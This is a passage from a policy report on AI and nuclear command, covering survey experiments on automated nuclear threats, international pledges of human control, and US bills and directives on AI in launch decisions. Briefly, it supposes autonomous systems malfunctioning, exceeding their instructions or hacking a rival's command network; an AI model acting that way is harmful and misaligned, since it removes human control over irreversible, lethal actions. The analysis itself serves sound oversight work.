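Explicit threats were more effective than vague ones. In the first study, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54% to 45%. MPs, on average, put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after the non-automated threat and 39.1% after the automated one.

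The effect of automation itself, compared with an explicit threat that left the decision to Putin, was less consistent:

| Respondents | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Opposition to crossing the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
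| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference (0.56 points) | Higher (0.18 on a seven-point scale) | No significant difference (1.61 points) |

The public found automated threats more credible in both studies, but its willingness to resist them was significantly lower only in the first. MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely whether or not a computer controlled the response, but were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when one did.

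This fits poorly with the steering-wheel theory, in which a threat works better because people are more convinced that it will be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Alternatively, an unprecedented machine may have given MPs a better excuse to give voters for backing down. The experiment did not test either explanation. Their 2026 article reports simply that automation made threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, which fits the first public study better than the results for MPs.

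The MPs' answers matter most because MPs influence policy, but the sample was small and the effect of automation was modest. Each MP also saw both threats, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them. And a survey cannot reproduce a real crisis, in which ministers would have secret intelligence, allies to consult and reason to doubt that the system was on. The experiments make it plausible that automation would help a state coerce others, but they do not establish how much.

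### What a state could gain by breaking a ban

If automated threats work even slightly better, states that accept a ban on automatic launch give up an advantage. The first study also found little to offset that advantage. Explicit nuclear threats made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to increase military spending significantly and less supportive of nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. A government that had decided to make an explicit threat might therefore expect little further diplomatic harm from automating it, although it would still have to accept the danger of an accident.

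A state could gain from merely appearing to break the ban. Respondents reacted to a report that Russia had switched on an automated system, and a successful bluff would produce the same report. Putin could announce such a system while secretly keeping the final decision. A ban on the system alone would allow this, so governments that want to remove the incentive to bluff would also have to forbid threats to launch automatically. The bluff would be difficult because other governments would look for evidence that a person could still intervene, but they could not safely ignore the threat unless they were confident it was false.

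Automation meant to coerce an adversary has to be public, which makes the breach easy to notice. A secret system like Perimeter could still reassure a country's own generals, and outsiders would find it much harder to detect. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest international agreements as a remedy. They list China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as having committed to limit automation, but not Russia, the country in their scenario.

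Perimeter also shows why the wording of a ban matters. As described, the system used simple sensors and fixed rules, so a ban on AI might not cover it. A requirement for human approval might not either, if the operator in the bunker counted as the human. Even the fully automatic version that Korobushin described required human approval, which the General Staff gave before any attack had occurred by sending an activation message and releasing part of the unlock codes. A firewall that accepted such advance authorisation would have let the launch order through. To exclude a system like Perimeter, a law or technical barrier would have to require a fresh decision after the alleged attack, by someone with enough independent information to reject the machine's conclusion.

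## International promises to keep humans in control

None of the international promises about AI and nuclear weapons requires a new human decision after an alleged attack, so none clearly rules out a system like Perimeter. Several governments have promised since 2022 to keep humans in control, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly called on every nuclear-armed state to ensure this. The statements are worded similarly but cover different parts of the launch process. All are political, so a government that broke one would not be violating a treaty.

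### What each text covers

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first of these promises, and one of the broadest, in a working paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Shanahan quotes their promise to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. "Informing" a decision would include the warning teams' confidence rating and the STRATCOM commander's briefing to the president, and "executing" it would include the work of the war room and the missile crews. The three governments did not say that a person must make the decision itself, presumably because they took that for granted.

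The paper does not mention AI, so its promise also covers simple sensors and fixed rules like Perimeter's. But it does not say how much of the work software can do before people lose control. For example, an officer with thirty seconds to approve an AI system's confidence rating is still "involved". Each government also decides for itself which actions are "critical", and could decide that producing the rating is critical but sorting the sensor data is not.

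The US made a stricter promise in its own Nuclear Posture Review that year to keep a "human in the loop" for the same actions, which requires a person to approve them, not just be involved. The review also covers orders to stop, since it refers to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that no other nuclear-weapon state recognised by the NPT had previously made this official policy.

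The State Department then tried to spread the principle beyond the three allies by drafting a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary statement for governments to endorse. According to Shanahan, the original draft repeated the 2022 clause as a best practice, with "should" in place of "will", but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. He cites the deletion as evidence that governments agree on human control in principle but not in practice.

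In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). This much narrower wording covers the choice an American president makes between about minute ten and minute seventeen of Blair's timetable. AI could assign the confidence rating beforehand and transmit the launch order afterwards without contradicting the statement. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, likewise separates the decision to use nuclear weapons from the integration of AI into NC3.

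A year later, the UN General Assembly returned to broader language in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other governments voluntarily how they put this into practice. In UN usage, "nuclear-weapon states" normally means only the five that the NPT recognises: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The request for published doctrines may therefore not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, although the general demand does.

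The table compares the three texts that address nuclear use directly.

| Step | Three-power paper, 2022 | Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | UN resolution, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing strike options in advance | If the government considers it critical | No | If the planning software counts as part of NC3 |
| Rating a missile warning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advising the leader | Yes | No | If the advisory software counts as part of NC3 |
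| Choosing to use nuclear weapons | Assumed | Yes | Yes |
| Sending and carrying out the order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gathering intelligence for conventional forces that also reaches nuclear commanders | If the government considers it critical | No | If the system counts as part of NC3 |

All three forbid a loss of human control, but none forbids AI at any of these steps. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official who also spoke to ChinaTalk, thinks this is right. He rejects the slogan "no AI in NC3" because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning.

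### How far one human decision extends

The word "decision" can also be read in different ways. Vaddi imagines a president, perhaps thirty years from now, approving a strike option that autonomous weapons near their targets then carry out without anyone approving each attack. The US has no nuclear delivery systems of this kind. Such systems would be compatible with the Biden-Xi statement, since a human would have decided to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 wording would be harder to satisfy, because choosing when and where each weapon strikes is surely critical to executing the decision.

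McGuire is certain only that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. He expects leaders to delegate many decisions after that, and thinks AI might even make some of the later ones about nuclear use. The Nuclear Posture Review's promise of a human in the loop "in all cases" seems to rule this out. McGuire himself suggested to colleagues in 2021 that the US renounce AI for nuclear decision-making. If even he expects exceptions in a war, foreign governments can hardly be sure what the promise means. He would still support a clear rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future.

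Chinese descriptions of the Lima statement vary too. The CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes it as a consensus that "nuclear weapons are always under human control" and calls this a clear red line. That wording would also cover how forces store, move and launch the weapons, whereas the two presidents mentioned only the decision to use them. An American official who relied on it would expect more than China had promised.

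China probably would not have participated without the narrow wording. Vaddi says the US worked for a couple of years to secure its participation, and McGuire notes that China rarely says anything about nuclear policy. Four months before the Lima meeting, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) called a formal pact on keeping humans in the loop "highly implausible". That prediction still holds, since the two governments did not sign a pact. Vaddi considers it a win that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but would not call it an agreement.

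### Why nuclear-armed states did not support the UN resolution

Mexico led the work on the UN resolution. UN General Assembly records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as its other original sponsors. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 1 December 2025, the full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to its voting record.

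Three of the opponents, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, had already made a similar promise in 2022. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made on behalf of all three, objected that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated the 2022 commitment almost word for word. The Trump administration was therefore reaffirming a promise from Biden's term. Because the statement was about AI, it also removed most of the doubt about whether the 2022 wording covered AI.

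Their objection has some basis. The resolution mentions that AI could help verify disarmament but not that it might improve missile warning. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* quotes Mexico arguing that governments should "avoid a narrative of the benefits" of military AI, because talk of efficiency encourages more efficient militarisation. But a lack of balance does not fully explain a vote against the resolution, because Japan also wanted risks and opportunities better balanced and it abstained, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

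The three governments may have objected more to the resolution's demands than to its lack of praise. Their own promise lets each of them decide which actions are critical, while the resolution applies to entire systems and asks governments to publish their doctrines and explain how they implement them. The US was also turning against international rules on military AI in general. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US voted against a broader resolution on the subject after supporting a similar one in 2024. The US delegation said the broader text might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI.

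Russia, North Korea and Israel also opposed that broader resolution, so they probably objected to more than the nuclear wording. None of the three has joined the 2022 or 2024 promises. Russia's absence matters most because its arsenal is comparable to the American one and it built Perimeter.

India abstained, but its delegate said that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which is roughly the position in the Biden-Xi statement. The delegate added that AI might improve NC3, that governments did not yet share an understanding of the key concepts, and that they should not stigmatise a whole technology. RSIS (2026) reports that all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against in the full Assembly. China and Pakistan did not vote against in committee, so they presumably abstained. China has continued to endorse human control in general terms. Its disarmament ambassador,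 Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, according to Baptista and Chen (2026) of Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. China also argues that governments should not use AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers.

Some supporters had doubts as well. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the resolution's original ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland said that the text did not address what human control specifically requires for nuclear weapons and gave too little detail about the next steps. It also abstained on a paragraph about AI's technical flaws, partly because malfunctions and intrusions affect all digital systems. This is a reasonable complaint, since the faulty chip of June 1980 was dangerous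 and had nothing to do with AI.

### NPT and US-China talks in 2026

The next NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, so it produced no joint commitment on AI. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the chair could not secure consensus even after cutting the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired three months earlier.

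The US and China made slightly more progress. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reported in early May that Presidents Trump and Xi had touched on AI in South Korea the previous October but had not discussed it since. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control and let experts from both governments discuss AI in nuclear operations. At a summit in Beijing later that month, the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists AI among the subjects of Xi's visit to Washington, planned for September.

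The new dialogue need not cover nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want it to remain a modest exchange of technical practices and not come to resemble arms control. They recommend sending technical experts along with senior officials, since an official meeting in Geneva in 2024 stalled. Such an exchange might be easier to sustain, but it might not settle what human control over nuclear weapons means. In November 2026, Perry World House wrote that governments had still not formally committed to renouncing AI that launches nuclear weapons on its own.

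### The September 2026 proposals

Researchers outside government have suggested more specific rules. *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, offers an American and a Chinese perspective on what the two countries could do next. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote the paper. Both took part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and CISS have run since 2019.

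Baptista and Chen describe proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Jiang proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

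The rule on cyberattacks would fill a gap in the earlier promises, which concern how a state controls its own nuclear weapons. A government could keep those promises while its AI agents broke into a rival's command network and convinced the rival that a first strike was coming. But the rule would allow attacks that a person ordered, such as those many players chose in Schneider's war games.

The shared definition might be more valuable. Jiang wants to prevent the two governments from using the same words to justify different degrees of automation, as they could with the Lima statement. For example, a definition could establish whether an officer who can reject a warning system's output but cannot see the sensor data behind it counts as controlling the system.

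A hotline would help only if officials on the other end answered it. Baptista and Chen cite the China scholar Carla Freeman, who doubts the value of the existing military crisis line because Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She says Chinese officials will not communicate in a crisis until top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. A message explaining that an AI system had acted by mistake would need to arrive within minutes.

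Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but the dialogue may have influenced policy before. At an event recorded by Brookings (2025), a speaker said that the dialogue's participants had agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle. The participants had also published a glossary of AI terms in August 2024, after finding that missing definitions made it hard to understand each other. They may not have caused the presidents' statement, since American officials were pursuing the same goal. Jiang (2026) writes that earlier unofficial US-China discussions called for attention to cyberattacks on nuclear command, but that neither country's official policy reflected this.

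### Whether the promises change anything

Critics can fairly say that these promises require governments to give up little. McGuire recalls that Defense Department officials thought his suggestion in 2021 was "weird", and that the sentence got into the Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. The department would probably have resisted harder if the promise had blocked something it wanted to build. Perry World House also notes that governments find it relatively easy to promise not to let an algorithm launch weapons by itself.

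Enforcement of these promises is even weaker. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or means of accountability. Saltini and Pan add that there is no simple way to verify the promises. They also think the promises may create a false sense of security.

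Saltini and Pan would instead set a limit on risk, such as less than one accidental launch in ten million years. Analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that follows an initial error through each safeguard that might stop it, and estimate the chance that every safeguard fails. Civil nuclear regulators already use this method. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of a reactor's operation. States could meet such a limit with different technologies, and the limit would cover errors that a human approves.

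Showing that a nuclear command system met the limit would be very hard. Suppose an AI system falsely reported a threat once a year, automatic checks missed one such error in a thousand, and every error that also got past the officers caused a launch. To meet the limit, the officers could miss only one in ten thousand of the errors that reached them. Even the record of 147 American threat assessments before June 1980, none of which ended in disaster, is statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as one in fifty. Saltini and Pan accept that confident estimates may be impossible, but think that trying to make them would at least show how little the promises guarantee. The attempt could do so even if governments never agreed on a number.

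Defenders of the promises argue that shared principles make precise measures easier to negotiate later. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, said in Beijing that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now but that countries broadly agreed on core principles, according to the South China Morning Post. Jiang's proposal for a common definition builds on the Lima statement, and the UN resolution quotes that statement and urges other governments to make similar ones. RSIS regards the resolution as a platform for further talks despite the opposition. The promises have also lasted longer than one might expect. The Trump administration restated the 2022 commitment when it voted against the resolution, and Congress has written a related principle into US law.

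Perry World House also disputes the claim that AI changes too fast for agreements to be useful. Armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement made now could cover systems whose design is not yet settled. Because companies develop much of the technology, some of the standards and tests for it are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing classified programs.

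The history of the texts only partly supports the defenders. The principle has spread, but China accepted a much narrower version than the three allies had, and the broad clause was dropped when the State Department sought wider endorsement. The promises have given diplomats a basis for further agreements, but governments have added little to them. Two years after the Lima meeting, the United States and China have not publicly defined human control or listed the functions it covers.

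The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must now turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. The association's September article suggests starting with a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states. It also proposes a move away from prompt retaliation and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. The Diplomat suggested in 2024 that the two countries look for common ground by examining the parts of the "loop" separately. They could begin with missile warning and agree that officers must be able to see the original sensor data before they approve an AI system's assessment. A promise that specific would give engineers a requirement to design for, although each government would still need a way to check that the other had complied.

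## United States law on AI and nuclear launch

Congress could make the American promises of human control legally binding, but so far it has done little more than endorse them. Its main statute on AI and nuclear weapons, from December 2024, states a policy without forbidding anything. Some members have proposed stricter rules since 2023, and in June 2026 a Senate committee approved a ban on using AI for the decision to launch. The wording matters because a policy that AI "should not" weaken nuclear safeguards is much easier to ignore than a rule that the defense secretary "may not" use AI for a named purpose. Even a strict rule achieves little if it applies to the wrong step or nobody can enforce it.

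### The 2023 bill and its funding ban

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck (three Democrats and a Republican) introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act. According to techyes' *Ai nuclear weapon launch ban bill markey lieu beyer buck*, the bill would have barred using federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous weapons system "that is not subject to meaningful human control".

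Congress often restricts the armed forces through their budget, because officials who spend money on something it has forbidden may face discipline or prosecution under the Antideficiency Act. This works well against a shipbuilding programme, which needs new money every year, but less well against an automatic launch system, because almost all of the system's cost would come from building and testing it. The clause concerned money for launching a weapon, so unless lawyers interpreted it to cover the earlier work too, officials would not break the law until the system launched a missile.

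The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have written into law the 2022 policy of keeping a human in the loop. Lieu also proposed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Kasperowicz, in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*, reported support from both parties but added that senior military leaders said they already followed the principle. A law would still be useful because the Pentagon can drop its own policy at any time.

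### A Pentagon rule on weapon design

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The 2023 version requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

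The directive does not require a person to control each weapon by hand. According to the congressional analyst Kelley Sayler, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), it can be enough for someone to assess the surroundings and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. An autonomous nuclear weapon of the kind Vaddi imagined might therefore comply. Software that rates missile warnings probably falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon.

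Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces use it. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". The FY2026 NDAA requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons in an unclassified document. The provision does not give Congress the power to block a waiver.

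The directive may already have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive. A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use judgement.

### Section 1638 and "positive human actions"

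Congress addressed AI and nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA. The section begins with a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. In it, Congress lists ways AI could help, such as making early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient, and urges care that AI does not make nuclear forces easier to compromise.

Under the law's statement of policy, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A positive action is presumably a deliberate step rather than a failure to object. On that reading, the principle would allow a system that waited for an officer to turn a key before sending the launch order, but not one that sent the order unless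 the officer cancelled it within a minute.

The policy is limited to "execution," which on Blair's timetable begins at about minute seventeen, once the president has chosen an option. It therefore protects the roles of the war room and the missile crews, on the assumption that a person has already made the choice. The Biden-Xi statement of the previous month covers only that choice.

*U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from the advocacy group Encode, credits Section 1638 with keeping final authorisation "firmly under human control". That reading is generous, because the section only states what AI "should not" do. It assigns no duties to officials, sets no penalty and requires no report to Congress. Lawyers could cite it when interpreting other laws, but a defense secretary who disregarded it would not clearly have broken a prohibition. Encode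 more accurately notes that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

### The Senate committee's ban

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the FY2027 NDAA, which would prohibit the use of autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, 2026). Most of the language on military AI came from a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

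Coons and Reed's bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would be binding, unlike section 1638. Under it, the defense secretary "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the decision to launch. The word "autonomy" is useful because it would probably cover a system like Perimeter, which a ban on AI alone might miss.

The nuclear ban is also stricter than the rest of the bill. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would have to keep human oversight and a manual override only until AI reached a reliability threshold. The bill also exempts ten categories of system from its reviews, including some weapons that no operator continuously monitors. Neither the threshold nor the exemptions apply to the nuclear ban, so it would remain in force however reliable AI became. The ban does apply "except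 as may be provided in another statute", but Congress can override any of its laws with a new one.

The least certain word in the ban is "for". Read narrowly, a rule against using AI "for the decision" means that AI must not make the decision. Read broadly, it also means that AI must not help a person make it, which would rule out software that recommended a strike option to the president. The narrow reading is more likely because the bill's opening policy is to maximise the use of AI as far as practicable, and a ban on all assistance would fit badly with that. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. If the narrow reading is right, that summary is too broad, because AI could still format and send the order after a person had decided.

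### Senator Gillibrand's bill

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June 2026, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, is almost the reverse of the committee's ban. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon, or to execute its launch or detonation. Its ban covers the steps before and after the decision to launch, but does not name the decision itself. A separate policy covers that decision more loosely, allowing AI to support people with analysis and recommendations but not to replace "accountable human judgment" in decisions about the use of force.

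The targeting ban would mainly affect the planners who prepare the black book. It would clearly forbid a program that chose the targets by itself, but it is less clear whether it would forbid one that proposed a list for planners to approve. The ban covers any use of AI "for the selection of targets", while the general policy permits recommendations, so a department that wanted the software could argue that its planners did the selecting. That argument would probably fail, because lawyers usually give a specific ban priority over a general policy.

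Another part of the bill makes this less certain. It lists the same two uses, nuclear target selection and launch execution, among the "high-consequence" applications that forces may use only with a senior official's written approval. If the bill bans these uses, there is nothing to approve. Gillibrand's drafters may have wanted a fallback in case other senators removed the ban. But while both provisions remain, an official could claim that approval makes the use legal.

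The bill treats missile warning more lightly. Its definition of a high-consequence application mentions any use relating to NC3, but the list of uses the secretary must designate omits warning. If the secretary did designate it, the department would have to test the software realistically, keep logs, plan for its failure and normally notify Congress 15 days before first use. The person responsible would also need access to the information behind the software's important outputs, "to the extent technically feasible". Such access would help officers facing something like the false attack of November 1979, but the feasibility qualifier weakens the requirement most for systems whose reasoning is hardest to reconstruct.

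### Where the FY2027 defence bill stands

As of 9 December 2026, the committee's ban was not law. In July, a motion to open debate on the committee's bill in the full Senate fell short, 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Instead of a Senate-passed bill, negotiators worked from the committee's draft and the version that the House passed on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) announced that they released a combined text on 8 December. The next day, *Congress is putting Iran war and counter-cartel oversight, and more, into law* (Myers, 2026) still described the bill as a draft.

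It is unclear whether the nuclear clause survived the negotiations. The committee's announcement does not mention it, and no section heading in the first two titles of the negotiated text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), refers to AI and nuclear launch. But those titles cover procurement and research, and the clause could appear much later, as section 1638 did in the FY2025 act. Reed helped write the clause and released the final text with the committee's Republican chairman, which may have improved the clause's chances. However, Liang described the House committee's version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. If the negotiators dropped the clause, section 1638 would remain the main statute on the subject.

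### Banning a decision and banning its inputs

None of these texts restricts AI at every step that leads to a launch. The table shows which steps each covers, on the most likely reading.

| Text | Rating a missile warning | Selecting targets | Deciding to launch | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | No | Funding ban if humans lack meaningful control | Funding ban if humans lack meaningful control | Funding ban if humans lack meaningful control |
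| Directive 3000.09 | No | Design rule for autonomous weapons | No | Design rule for autonomous weapons |
| Section 1638 | No specific rule | No specific rule | Assumes that the president decides | Policy of positive human actions |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | Probably not | No | Ban | Probably not |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | Senior approval, if the secretary designates it | Ban | Policy of human judgement | Ban |

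Suppose that an AI system for analysing satellite images wrongly concludes that a rival is preparing its mobile missiles for launch. In response, planning software moves an option to destroy those missiles to the top of the president's list. The president believes both results and orders the strike. Nobody has broken the committee's ban, because a person made the decision. Gillibrand's bill would forbid the planning software if it had selected the targets, but it would not forbid the analysis that made the strike seem necessary.

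Lawmakers could try to close this gap by banning every AI input, but they would struggle to define what counts as an input. A president's choice may depend on weather forecasts, translated intercepts and reports on which bombers are ready to fly. Both Senate bills also use a 2020 law's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives. Read broadly, the definition could include older missile-warning software.

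Two proposals in the House would regulate AI that informs decisions about force, without banning it. The House Armed Services Committee's draft would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI that might "support, recommend, or materially influence" those decisions, including systems for planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover far more of the launch process than the Senate committee's ban, but the Pentagon would decide what they require.

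The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Beyer and two other representatives introduced in July, is more demanding. For five years, it would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The officers who dismissed the simulated attack of November 1979 made a similar check when they compared NORAD's display with direct sensor data. But the bill applies only to targets, not to warnings, and it exempts missile defence. Lawmakers could write a comparable rule for nuclear warning by requiring officers to see at least one sensor feed not processed by AI before they assign a confidence rating.

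### Why some lawmakers and officers resist a wider ban

A ban on inputs would rule out uses of AI that many officers want. Kasperowicz reported that advisers on AI at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, hoped to use it to assess data faster and offer commanders options, with people making the final decisions. They were discussing tactical decisions, but McGuire made much the same case for AI in nuclear early warning.

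Several of the lawmakers who want limits share this enthusiasm. In Section 1638, praise for AI in early warning and planning comes before any mention of safeguards, and Coons and Reed combined their nuclear ban with a policy of maximising military AI. The committee therefore probably kept its text narrow on purpose. That may also explain why the Republican majority accepted it, since a ban that doesn't cover warning, planning and communications takes away little that the Pentagon wants. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik and colleagues).

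A detailed statute may also soon be out of date. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress chooses strict rules for autonomous weapons, it could let them expire after a year or two so that members have to revisit them. An expiry date would make little sense for a ban on AI launch decisions, because the case for the ban does not depend on the current state of the technology. An expiry date makes more sense for rules about testing or about which inputs need a second source.

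The case against restricting AI is stronger for missile warning than for targeting, because minutes matter when officers are assessing an attack, while planners do most of their work in peacetime and can work more slowly. Gillibrand's ban on AI targeting would therefore hinder the military less than a similar ban on AI warning. It might also prevent fewer disasters, because planners and lawyers have time to catch mistakes in a target list.

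Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons* cites a national poll in which 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and not be left entirely to AI. Polling like this does not settle how far a ban should go, because someone could hold that view and still want AI to look for missiles.

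### AI suppliers' own limits

Companies can also restrict how the Pentagon uses their models through their supply terms. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang writes that the Pentagon responded in February and March with unprecedented coercive action against the company. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) cites attempts to "blacklist" AI companies over such limits as one reason for the bill.

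Neither limit in that dispute specifically concerned nuclear weapons. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would presumably cover a system that launched missiles by itself, but not software that rated a warning or ranked strike options.

Suppliers may soon find it harder to enforce any limits on how their systems are used. NSPM-11 calls for contracts that bar suppliers from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy.

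If suppliers must accept any lawful use, the limits on AI in nuclear command depend on what Congress has made unlawful. Section 1638 may not make anything unlawful. A ban such as the Senate committee's would make it unlawful to automate a launch decision, so a company could refuse to help without breaking its agreement.

### Who could enforce the rules

Pentagon officials would mostly be enforcing these rules on their own department. Under the Coons-Reed bill, the under secretary for research and engineering would review AI systems before development and before use, and the office that tests weapons would check whether they work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee's draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which might reveal a dangerous nuclear application before it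 caused harm.

Congress could hold hearings, withhold money or demand documents, but only if it knew what the department was doing. The Coons-Reed bill would require a report every year until 2037. Gillibrand's bill would give Congress earlier notice of sensitive uses, but in extraordinary circumstances the secretary could wait until 48 hours after deployment. Courts would probably play little part, because few people could show that a secret planning tool had harmed them personally and judges are reluctant to intervene in military operations.

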